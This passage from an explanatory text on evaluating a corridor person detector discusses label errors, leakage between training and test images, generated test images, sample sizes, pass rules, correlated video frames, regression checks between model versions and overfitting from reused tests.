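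A detector that classifies every image correctly will score only about 97.8 percent, because it will disagree with the 2.2 percent of labels that are wrong. It would fail a test that requires 98 percent, while a detector that had learned the labellers' mistakes from similar training labels could pass. The 2.2 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 11 wrong labels in 500 images. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent.

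When the labels are boxes, labelling errors can make the measured miss rate too high or too low. In the firm's test for people seen from behind, the detector found 54 of 60 labelled people, a miss rate of 10 percent, and raised 3 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the annotators overlooked three people, so there were really 63. If the three false alarms were those people, the true miss rate is 6 in 63, or 9.5 percent, and there were no false alarms. If the detector overlooked them too, the true miss rate is 9 in 63, or 14.3 percent.

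Overlooked objects are also the main label error in public test sets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four datasets and had experts check samples of the images. The original labels missed about 11 percent of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13 percent in COCO, 19 percent in Pascal VOC and 42 percent in KITTI. The KITTI figure is high partly because it includes regions that the original labellers deliberately marked as "don't care".

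Many of the missing labels are for small or doubtful objects. In COCO, the count fell from 16,219 to 2,685 when the team included only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose label had a probability of at least 0.8, based on the annotators' answers. A person sitting at the far end of the corridor is about 36 pixels tall, so the firm should expect some of its worst labels in one of its most important tests.

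Better labels can change which detector scores best. On KITTI, the average precision of the detector RT-DETR fell from 78.5 to 27.3 with the new labels, while that of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues say the rankings across their datasets were largely stable, but these two detectors changed places. They suspect that detectors tuned to the original data had become biased towards it. Such a detector may have learned to ignore the kinds of object that the labellers skipped.

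Software can find only some of these errors. *Wake Vision* tried Confident Learning, which uses a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 1,672 test images, of which 267 were mislabelled. In the 2026 comparison by Penquitt and colleagues, the best method was to review the detector's most confident boxes among those that matched no label. It did better than three purpose-built methods. On COCO, it found about half of the errors, and 38 percent of the boxes it flagged were real errors.

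The firm's tests are small enough for people to check every image. The labellers shouldn't see the detector's output while they work, because people tend to accept a suggestion. For kitchen objects in COCO, showing annotators a proposed class raised its average share of the answers by 17 percentage points, although there was no such effect on KITTI. The firm also shouldn't review only the images on which the detector and the label disagree. For yes-or-no labels, correcting those images can only raise the detector's score, and the review would miss the images on which both are wrong.

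### Separation from the training images

A correctly labelled test image is of little use if the detector was trained on the same image. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes *leakage* as information that enters during training but is usually unavailable when the model is in use, and notes that it tends to inflate performance estimates.

The simplest form is a copied picture. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched seven popular datasets for pairs of images whose CLIP embeddings were very close together. In every dataset, the training and test sets shared images. Identical images usually made up less than 3 percent of a test set, and nearly identical ones up to 7 percent. The true figures may be higher, because the similarity threshold was so strict that it caught only 16 percent of copies that the researchers had deliberately cropped,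 recoloured or otherwise altered. One of the seven datasets is Open Images. *Wake Vision* keeps Open Images' division into training and test images, so it may have inherited some of the copies.

Video creates many more near-copies. A camera that records ten frames a second produces hundreds of similar pictures of one person walking down the corridor. If the firm splits the frames at random, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) found a split that still leaked after they were removed. The remedy is to keep each recorded sequence entirely in one set.

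The same paper tests a split of unknown quality by deliberately leaking some test images into the training set, retraining the model and measuring how much the score rises. Leaking 10 to 20 percent could improve the score greatly on a clean split, but the score never rose by more than 5 percent on a split that already had leakage.

Separate sequences can still show the same places. In nuScenes, a driving dataset, about 85 percent of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample because the cars returned to the same streets, according to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023). Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how this overlap affects models that plan a car's path. In the benchmark they studied, 89.6 percent of test scenes were within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a split whose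 training and test sets shared no places, then compared the two versions on scenes that neither was trained on.

When no place appeared in both the training and test sets, the three models that used sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points on a 100-point driving score, while a model that used no sensors lost 1.5. For the model with the largest loss, the loss was 6.9 points in places where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere, which strongly suggests that it had memorised places. These models plan routes, so the numbers don't apply to person detectors. But a detector on a fixed corridor camera has an even simpler background to memorise.

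Whether repeated places are a fault depends on what the firm wants to claim. If the detector will only run in these four corridors, testing it there is fair, and knowing the empty background is useful as long as the background stays the same. If the firm wants to sell the system for other buildings, it needs test images from a building that isn't in the training set. Similarly, a test with staff who also appear in the training images may be fair for those staff but not for visitors.

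### Altered and generated images

Real pictures of rare situations are slow to collect, so developers also alter existing ones. A *metamorphic test* checks whether the outputs for an original and an altered image stand in the expected relation, as CheckList's invariance tests do. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a tool for detectors called MetaOD, which works as follows:

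1. It cuts objects out of a large set of photographs.
2. For a new background photograph, it picks an object that resembles those already there and scales it to their average size.
3. It pastes the object near an existing one without overlapping it.
4. It runs the detector on both versions and compares the boxes, ignoring the pasted object because it may look unnatural. If another box appears, disappears or shifts too far, the test has found an error.

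In the corridor, the firm could paste a second person beside the first and expect the detector still to find the first.

Wang and Su tested eight detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found errors in 38,345 of 292,206 altered images (13 percent). This result is now mainly of historical interest, and it doesn't estimate how often the detectors failed on ordinary photographs. Their tool pasted objects near existing ones because a pilot study had shown that this caused more errors than random placement (2,529 against 1,454). About a quarter of the errors came from moving an object that had already caused one. The tool also treated the detector's output on the original photograph as the truth, so, like an invariance test, it missed errors that the detector made on both the original and the altered image.

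Newer tools generate the whole picture. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* introduces HyNeA, which uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into a picture step by step. HyNeA generates a street scene, runs the detector on it, and uses the output to adjust an added network that steers the diffusion model. It repeats this until the detector no longer recognises the chosen kind of object, while a penalty on large changes keeps the picture close to the first version. HyNeA made YOLOv8, a widely used detector, fail in all 50 driving cases, after an average of about six detector runs.

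That success rate is weak evidence of how reliable YOLOv8 is, because HyNeA keeps changing the picture until the detector fails. The change may also remove the object itself, in which case the detector may be right not to report it. Human raters judged that the intended object was still present in about 79 percent of HyNeA's pictures, but they saw only pictures of things like pizzas and sharks, not the street scenes.

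The evaluation doesn't compare the generated failures with failures on real photographs, so it doesn't show whether one predicts the other. Domino's caption of the woman with a broom is a reason for caution, because the classifier was mostly right on new pictures that matched it. If HyNeA makes the detector miss people beside a red fire door, the firm can film people beside that door and compare the miss rate with the rest of the corridor. If the rates are about the same, the failure probably came from the way the picture was generated. Until the firm has made that comparison, it should use generated images to look for new conditions and leave them out of the pass rule.

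## Deciding how many images to use and what counts as a pass

The corridor firm has to decide how many images each of its twelve tests needs and how many errors to allow. Practitioners often use very few images. Kraft (2022), in *How to select the best machine learning models for computer vision?*, describes building regression sets of 10 to 50 images to follow a model's performance on sensitive cases. He had once chosen a model on its overall scores, then found at an internal demonstration that it had become worse at that site. A set this small can reveal a large drop like that one, but it can't show that a miss rate is low, even if the detector finds everyone in it.

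### What a perfect score shows

Suppose each test image shows one person, and the detector misses a share p of all the people in the slice. If the firm draws n images from the slice at random and independently, the number of misses follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(k misses) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Misses are independent if a miss on one image doesn't change the chance of a miss on another, which is roughly true of strangers filmed on different days.

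For a perfect score, k is 0 and the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n. A detector that misses 10 percent of people will therefore find everyone in a 20-image test 12 percent of the time. This probability falls as the miss rate rises, reaching 5 percent at a miss rate of 13.9 percent, which is called the upper 95 percent confidence bound. In general the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for small trials of new treatments.

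| Images, none missed | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The *rule of three* in the last column is a shortcut. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so n × p comes to about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. None of the published series checked in the paper included a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

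The same arithmetic applies to any group within a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for age and gender subgroups. If the detector finds all 100 people in the firm's test, but only 12 of them are over 60, the bound for people over 60 is 22 percent.

The more people the detector misses, the more people the test needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate in a slice is below 5 percent, the firm needs 59 people if the detector misses none, 93 if it misses one and 208 if it misses five. At the lower confidence threshold, the firm's detector found 57 of 60 people seen from behind, which met the rule of at most 5 percent missed. But the upper bound on the miss rate for that result is 12.4 percent, so a customer can't conclude from the pass that the detector misses at most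 one person in twenty.

The firm could also accept less confidence. With 80 percent confidence, a perfect score on 20 images gives a bound of 7.7 percent instead of 13.9. Carter and Woolson think a looser standard is reasonable when a small study is used only to decide whether a treatment deserves a larger study. That standard would suit a test used to choose which model versions to examine further, but it is harder to defend for a test the firm shows to customers.

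### Two ways for a pass rule to go wrong

A pass rule can reject a good detector or accept a bad one. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli call the chances of these errors the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. The table gives the probability that a detector passes under each of three rules, all of which require it to find 95 percent of the people in the test.

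| True miss rate | Must find 19 of 20 | Must find 95 of 100 | Must find 190 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 74% | 62% | 58% |
| 10% | 39% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 7% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

With 20 images, a detector that misses one person in ten has a 39 percent chance of passing, so a team that trained five such detectors would probably see at least one pass. With 100 images, each detector's chance of passing falls to 6 percent.

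A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 5 percent meets the stated requirement, but it fails the 100-image test 38 percent of the time because its results scatter on both sides of the limit. Adding images doesn't solve this problem. The firm should therefore choose one miss rate at which a detector should almost always pass, say 2 percent, and another at which it should almost always fail, say 10 percent. The firm can then look for a number of images and a limit that separate the two. The system's safety needs should determine how high the second rate can be.

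Certification bodies face the same choice. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), from an industry group called the FIDO Alliance, set rules for certifying fingerprint, face and other biometric logins. The basic levels required 25 test subjects and let the system wrongly reject its rightful user in up to 7 percent of cases. The stricter levels required 245 subjects, allowed 5 percent, and lowered the limit on accepting an impostor from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. It makes sense to require more subjects when the error limits are stricter, since 25 people can't support a claim about a small rate of rejection.

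### Passing twelve tests at once

Suppose each of the firm's twelve tests contains 100 independent trials and allows five errors. In the three tests that use empty corridors, an error is a false alarm. A detector with an error rate of 2 percent in every slice passes each test 98.5 percent of the time. If results are independent between tests, it passes all twelve 83 percent of the time, so the firm would reject this good detector about once in six attempts. A detector with an error rate of 5 percent in every slice would pass all twelve only 0.3 percent of the time. With 20 images per test and one error allowed, even the 2 percent detector would fail the suite more often than not.

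The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the risk the firm will tolerate by the number of tests. If a good detector should fail the suite at most 5 percent of the time, it may fail each test at most 0.42 percent of the time. Allowing six errors in 100 instead of five meets this limit, and the 2 percent detector then passes every test 95 percent of the time. The correction doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is useful because a detector that does badly on people at a distance will probably also do badly on people sitting at the far end.

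But the looser limit also makes bad detectors more likely to pass. One that misses 10 percent of people seen from behind would pass that test 12 percent of the time instead of 6. Only more images reduce both risks. With 200 trials per test and ten errors allowed, the detector with a 2 percent error rate passes all twelve tests 97 percent of the time, and a detector that misses 10 percent of people in one slice passes that slice's test less than 1 percent of the time. This requires 2,400 independent trials instead of 1,200.

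Requiring a detector to pass every test doesn't give a bad one extra chances, because a detector that is poor in one slice can't pass the suite more often than it passes that slice's test. But a firm does give it extra chances if it runs twelve tests and advertises whichever ones the detector passed. Under the original rule, which allows five errors in 100, a detector with a 10 percent error rate in every slice has a 51 percent chance of passing at least one test. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the firm would have to allow no more than two errors in 100. Running the same tests on successive model versions creates a similar problem.

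### Why video frames count for less

Suppose the firm builds a test from 300 video frames, made up of ten 30-frame clips that each show a different person. Because neighbouring frames look so similar, the detector is likely to either find the person in most frames of a clip or miss them in most.

Statisticians measure this likeness as a correlation, which is 0 when two frames from one clip are no more alike in their results than two frames from different clips, and 1 when the detector gets every frame of a clip right or every frame wrong. With m frames per clip and a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent images is the number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. If each clip has 30 frames and r is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 frames count as about 19 independent images. The bound after a perfect score is then over 14 percent, compared with 1 percent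 for 300 independent images.

Longer clips barely help. With this correlation, ten clips of 100 frames are still worth just under 20 images, and ten clips of any length can't be worth more than 20. The same 300 frames spread over 100 clips of three frames each would be worth 150 images, so the firm should spend its time filming more people on more days.

The firm has to estimate the correlation, because it depends on the detector and the scene. It is not always close to 1. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras in Variable Ambient Lighting* (2018) describes an experiment with 180 images taken a second apart by three street cameras. An early version of the detector YOLO found an object in one image and missed it in the next, although it was still there. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that frames taken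 from a moving car are probably highly correlated when they are less than a metre apart, and that little correlation is left after ten metres. There is no equivalent distance for a fixed camera, which may show the same person in the same chair all afternoon.

The correlation can't be estimated from a perfect score, because no clip did worse than any other. The *bootstrap*, a common method for dependent data, repeatedly draws clips at random from the test and measures how much the miss rate varies between draws. If the detector missed nobody, every draw gives a miss rate of zero, so the estimated uncertainty is also zero. Fogliato (2023) found a milder version of this problem in face verification, where bootstrap intervals were much too narrow when the error rate was close to zero. A more cautious method is to count each clip as one image, so that ten clips without a miss give an upper bound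 of 26 percent on the miss rate.

Ignoring correlations between samples makes it easy to produce impressive numbers. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which introduces a dataset of aerial footage of pedestrians, counts more than 600 billion comparisons between frames of different people and derives a smallest measurable error rate of about 1.6 in ten billion. It acknowledges that this figure would rise if the calculation allowed for correlated errors. The FIDO Alliance makes a smaller concession by counting up to four fingers of one person as separate test subjects. Testing four fingers from one person surely provides more information than testing one, but probably less than testing one finger from each of four people.

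### Hand-picked and random images

These formulas don't apply to images that somebody chose because they looked difficult. Suppose a developer picks 20 awkward pictures of people behind trolleys and the detector misses eight. The 40 percent miss rate describes only those 20 pictures, and a colleague with a different idea of "awkward" might have got 10 percent or 70 percent. Even a perfect score wouldn't justify the 13.9 percent bound, because that bound assumes random draws from the slice.

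A detector that copes with hard cases won't necessarily do as well on ordinary ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the argument that it would, as applied to machines, which engineers can test under heavier loads than they will meet in use. The argument requires an identifiable kind of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and software usually has neither. They regard stress testing as mainly an aid to debugging. The argument is a little stronger for detectors, because people who are small in the image or badly lit tend to be harder to find. But a picture can be easy for a person and hard for a detector, so a developer looking for hard scenes may leave it out.

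Hand-picked images are much better than random ones at exposing a suspected fault. Suppose 2 percent of people in the corridors carry large boxes and the detector misses half of them. A random sample of 100 people would contain about two with boxes, and would have a 37 percent chance of showing no such miss. If the firm instead collects five independent pictures of people with boxes, it has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

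The firm can meet both aims by sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by how common each group is. Say random footage shows that 10 percent of people in the corridors are partly hidden. If the detector misses 20 percent of a random sample of partly hidden people and 2 percent of a random sample of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 percent. The firm can then include many hard cases without inflating the overall miss rate.

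Some of the twelve tests can't meet this standard. The firm staged the scenes of people kneeling because its cameras had recorded hardly any, so it can't draw a random sample. It can still set a pass rule for that test and treat a failure as a reason to improve the detector. But any miss rate it calculates is for people kneeling on request, who may choose a tidier spot and a more visible pose than a technician reaching for a socket.

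### Very low failure rates

Missing a few people in a hundred may be tolerable for a light switch. If the firm offered the detector to stop a machine when somebody comes near it, customers would want a far lower miss rate, and the test would need proportionally more images. Showing that the miss rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million independent images with no misses.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, worked through this problem for ordinary software in the early 1990s. They considered a flight system required to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also examined whether engineers could predict reliability from how quickly they were removing bugs. For one program,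 the model they used implied that finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years.

Detectors reach the same limit sooner because they process so many images. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a system classifying ten images a second needs an accuracy of 99.999997 percent to fail only once in a thousand hours, the most lenient level in aviation. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 108 million independent images without an error. The calculation treats every misclassified image as a failure, which is too strict for a system that gets another look a tenth of a second later.

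Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of showing directly that a self-driving car's vision is safe enough. They started from German road deaths in 2019 and assumed one labelled frame every ten metres, a car ten times safer than a human driver, and half of the remaining risk allotted to perception errors. Even with these favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion frames, and labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

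*Bayesian* analysts reply that people always know something before a test. They write down how plausible each failure rate seems beforehand (the *prior*), then use the test results to update those probabilities. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent. The rule ignores any good reason doctors already had to expect the new agent to be about as safe as the old one. Winkler and colleagues used a prior based on that expectation and got a 95 percent upper limit of 0.11 percent.

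They also show that an upper bound isn't always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare disorder, which she did have, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three for the false positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 percent, while using the average of their own Bayesian estimate put it at about 5 percent. The rule of three gave the lower figure because it overstated the false positive rate.

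The weakness of the reply is that the estimate can depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose the corridor firm's earlier experience is equivalent to 2 misses among 100 people, and the new detector then finds everyone in a 20-image test. The firm's estimate of the miss rate falls from 2 percent to 1.7 percent. An analyst who began by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would estimate 4.5 percent from the same images. Even priors meant to represent knowing nothing can give different results. Winkler and colleagues compared several of them, and after 20 trials without a failure the resulting 95 percent limits ranged from almost zero to 13.3 percent.

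Littlewood and Strigini applied this reasoning to safety. Under one plausible way of representing ignorance, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. In their example, an engineer could conclude after those 1,000 hours that the software had an even chance of lasting a million only if they had put the chance at about 46 percent before the test, so the test raised their estimate by just 4 percentage points.

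The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the claim requires. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had read a hard numerical limit into their earlier paper. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the automatic checking of results were correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

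Testing the parts of a system separately can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar are tested on the same 1,000 representative pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the person. With a uniform prior, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and the estimate for the combined system is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach a similar figure.

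The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for the example. Two networks given the same camera image are unlikely to fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers on simple pictures, varying their training data, design and starting values. The errors of even the most different pair had a correlation of close to 0.6. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, both will miss about 600 people in a million, so the second detector removes less than half of the misses.

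## Reusing the tests on each new version of the model

The calculations so far assume that the firm runs each test once, on a detector that nobody has adjusted in response to the result. In practice, the firm will train a new version every few weeks and rerun the same twelve tests, which lets it compare versions on identical images. But the engineers also learn which images the detector gets wrong, and once they act on that knowledge, a pass becomes weaker evidence.

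### The release routine

Before training a new version, the firm freezes the images, labels and pass rules. The new version may need a different confidence threshold, because its scores may run higher or lower, and the firm should choose that threshold on other images before it runs the tests. For each candidate, it then does the following:

1. It runs the candidate and the current release on every test.
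2. It applies the pass rules to the candidate.
3. It lists every person the current release found and the candidate misses, and every new false alarm.
4. It releases the candidate, blocks it, or waives a failed test and records why.

The program that runs the tests has to stay fixed too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two revisions of the test program for a video model. The model, the videos and the tests stayed the same, but one revision changed the outcomes of 11 of the 506 tests and the other changed 214. A rule that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted both revisions.

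Software can enforce such a routine. The system described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) checks each new model against conditions such as "at least one point more accurate than the old one" or "changes at most 10 percent of the predictions". *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) sets stricter release rules for a small language model. Accuracy on each earlier release's held-out tests may fall by at most 5 percentage points, a check that nobody ran counts as a failure, and a rollback command restores the previous release.

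The firm needs its fixed pass rules as well as limits on the drop from one release to the next, because small drops add up. If each of five releases misses one more person in a hundred than the last, the miss rate rises from 2 percent to 7 percent without a large drop at any release.

### New failures behind a better average

In the Earley Information Science podcast *Beyond Aggregate Metrics* (2023), Gordon Hart describes a gun detector for airport X-ray scanners that found 99.5 percent of the guns in a very large test set. A security director tried it on what he took to be the easiest case, a prop gun alone in an empty bin, and the detector missed it. The team had been reducing false alarms in similar scenes, and the overall score didn't show that this had made the detector miss guns in them. Hart now sells a testing platform, so he has a commercial reason to tell this story, but the corridor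 firm could easily make the same mistake. Training the detector to ignore coats might make it miss people standing beside them.

Comparing versions image by image exposes such losses. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term *negative flip* for an image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test images. Suppose the firm's test for partly hidden people has 100 images with one person in each:

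| | New version finds the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the person | 92 | 3 |
| Old version misses the person | 4 | 1 |

The miss rate has improved from 5 to 4 percent, but the negative flip rate is 3 percent of all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the cases the old model got right, which would give 3 in 95, or 3.2 percent. The two rates differ much more when the old model got many cases wrong.

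Negative flips are common even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the images, but they differed on 10.4 percent, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2 percent. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a rate of 3 percent. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language models when the new version was only slightly better than the old.

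Training can reduce the negative flip rate. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, with extra weight on images the old model got right. In one comparison, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new categories, which makes negative flips more common. Their method reduced the rate from 9.15 to about 6 percent on ImageNet. The firm's detector should make far fewer errors than these classifiers, so its negative flip rate will be lower. A version that misses 4 percent of people can't have a negative flip rate above 4 percent.

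A rule that forbids negative flips would block nearly every release, so the firm should look at the three new misses instead. If all three people are pushing trolleys, it should film more people with trolleys before it releases anything. If the three have nothing in common, ordinary variation between training runs is a good explanation for both the misses and the four improvements.

The firm might prefer a statistical rule. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two such rules, both of which allow a new model to be worse than the old one by up to a set tolerance in each slice. Under the lenient rule, the firm releases the model unless the data show that it exceeds the tolerance. Under the strict rule, the firm releases it only if the data show that it stays within the tolerance. The lenient rule is the obvious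 choice, but it is dangerous because it is easy to pass with little data, when almost no drop is statistically significant.

They simulated a model with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice, in which performance on one slice had dropped by 0.022, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.020. The lenient rule released the model in 99.7 percent of trials and the strict rule in 2.6 percent. The lenient rule also does badly with larger drops. In another of their examples, the true drop was 0.20, the tolerance 0.05 and the standard error 0.10, and the lenient rule released the model 56 percent of the time.

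The strict rule needs a lot of data. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tested their procedure on pictures of handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because there were too few examples to justify a change. Suppose the firm's two versions are equally good, with 3 percent of all people found only by the old version and another 3 percent only by the new one. The firm would need about 930 independent images in that slice to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the new version is at most 2 points worse. With 100 images, it can use the comparison to find faults but can't certify that a slice hasn't got worse.

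### Training on the failures

Suppose the detector misses 12 of the 100 people carrying large boxes. The engineers open the 12 images, see brown cardboard held in front of the chest, film 500 similar scenes and retrain. The next version misses only 2. It may have learned to find people carrying boxes in general, or only people behind brown cardboard in this corridor. Tesla's stop-sign results improved through the same kind of cycle, and the published figures don't show whether the improvement was general or similarly narrow.

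Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, separated them for language models. They used the CheckList test suites for three tasks. These suites group test cases into functions, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and group the functions into classes, such as negation. They trained BERT models on some of the test cases, then scored the models on new cases of the same functions, on functions left out of the training, and on whole classes left out of it.

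The table shows results for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases. Each score combines the average pass rate on the suite with the result on an ordinary test set, and is high only if both are high.

| Task | No training on the suite | New cases of trained functions | Functions left out | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 73 | 94 | 90 | 80 |
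| Recognising paraphrases | 75 | 94 | 79 | 76 |
| Answering questions about a text | 68 | 90 | 68 | 64 |

For question answering, the models improved by 22 points on the functions they had trained on but did not improve on the others. A developer who looked only at the trained functions would have seen large improvements in all three tasks.

Training on test cases without ordinary data could do far more damage. One question-answering model trained this way still passed most of the suite, but its share of exactly correct answers on the ordinary test fell from 84.6 to 3.8 percent. A model can easily pass an invariance test by giving the same answer every time, and a sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95 percent of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47 percent were negative.

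CheckList generates many of its cases from sentence templates, so they resemble each other more than photographs do, and the sizes of these effects won't carry over to a detector. The gap between trained and untrained functions still matters for the firm. The engineers can use new images of people with boxes to check whether they repaired that slice, as AdaVision did with held-out images for its topics. But those images can't show whether the detector also copes better with people carrying ladders. To check that, the firm has to keep a few situations out of its training effort and leave any failures it finds there unrepaired.

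### Overfitting without training on the test

Engineers can also fit a detector to a test without training on anything like its images. The simplest way is to try many versions until one passes. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link to acne, where if enough colours are tested, one will appear to be linked to it. A detector that misses 10 percent of people passes a 100-image test 6 percent of the time, but if engineers try 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70 percent. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same people, so the real chance would be lower.

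The problem can be worse when each result influences the next attempt, which researchers call *adaptive overfitting*. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 20,000 artificial examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could be expected to label more than half of new examples correctly. They trained on half of the examples and kept the rest as a *holdout*, or separate test set. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout because they had used the holdout to choose the attributes.

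Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The program compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they aren't, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times. This prevented the overfitting in the same experiment, but that holdout had 10,000 examples. With 100 images, a measured miss rate near 5 percent already varies by about 2 percentage points in either direction by chance, and extra noise would make it almost useless.

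Outside such demonstrations, the damage from reusing a test set has usually been small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, accuracy fell overall, but the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the winner. The two scores generally agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions, and any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than one percentage point.

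This is good evidence about large benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the firm's tests are safe. The competitions with large gaps included one that had only 90 examples in its public test set and one whose roughly 4,000 examples came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers and don't attribute the gaps to adaptive overfitting, since small test sets also give noisy scores. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, a hundred times the size of one of the firm's tests.

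ImageNet also has 1,000 categories. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that, in the worst case, a test with many categories is harder to overfit than one with two. When they deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, their best method gained only about 3 points after using 5,000 scores. A test of whether a person is present has only two categories, so it has less of this protection.

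The firm also gets twelve results per version instead of one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks using either one overall score or a set of scores by task. The attacker's model came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49 percent of trials with the overall score and 95 percent with scores by task. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

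Above all, the firm's engineers look at the failed images, whereas Kaggle's contestants never saw the test labels. Even ordinary tuning, where developers adjust settings to raise a score, can cause overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a large 2025 reanalysis which found that this is common and usually mild but sometimes severe. The firm should keep trusting its tests to reveal failures, but it shouldn't quote customers the miss rate from a test its engineers have already worked on.

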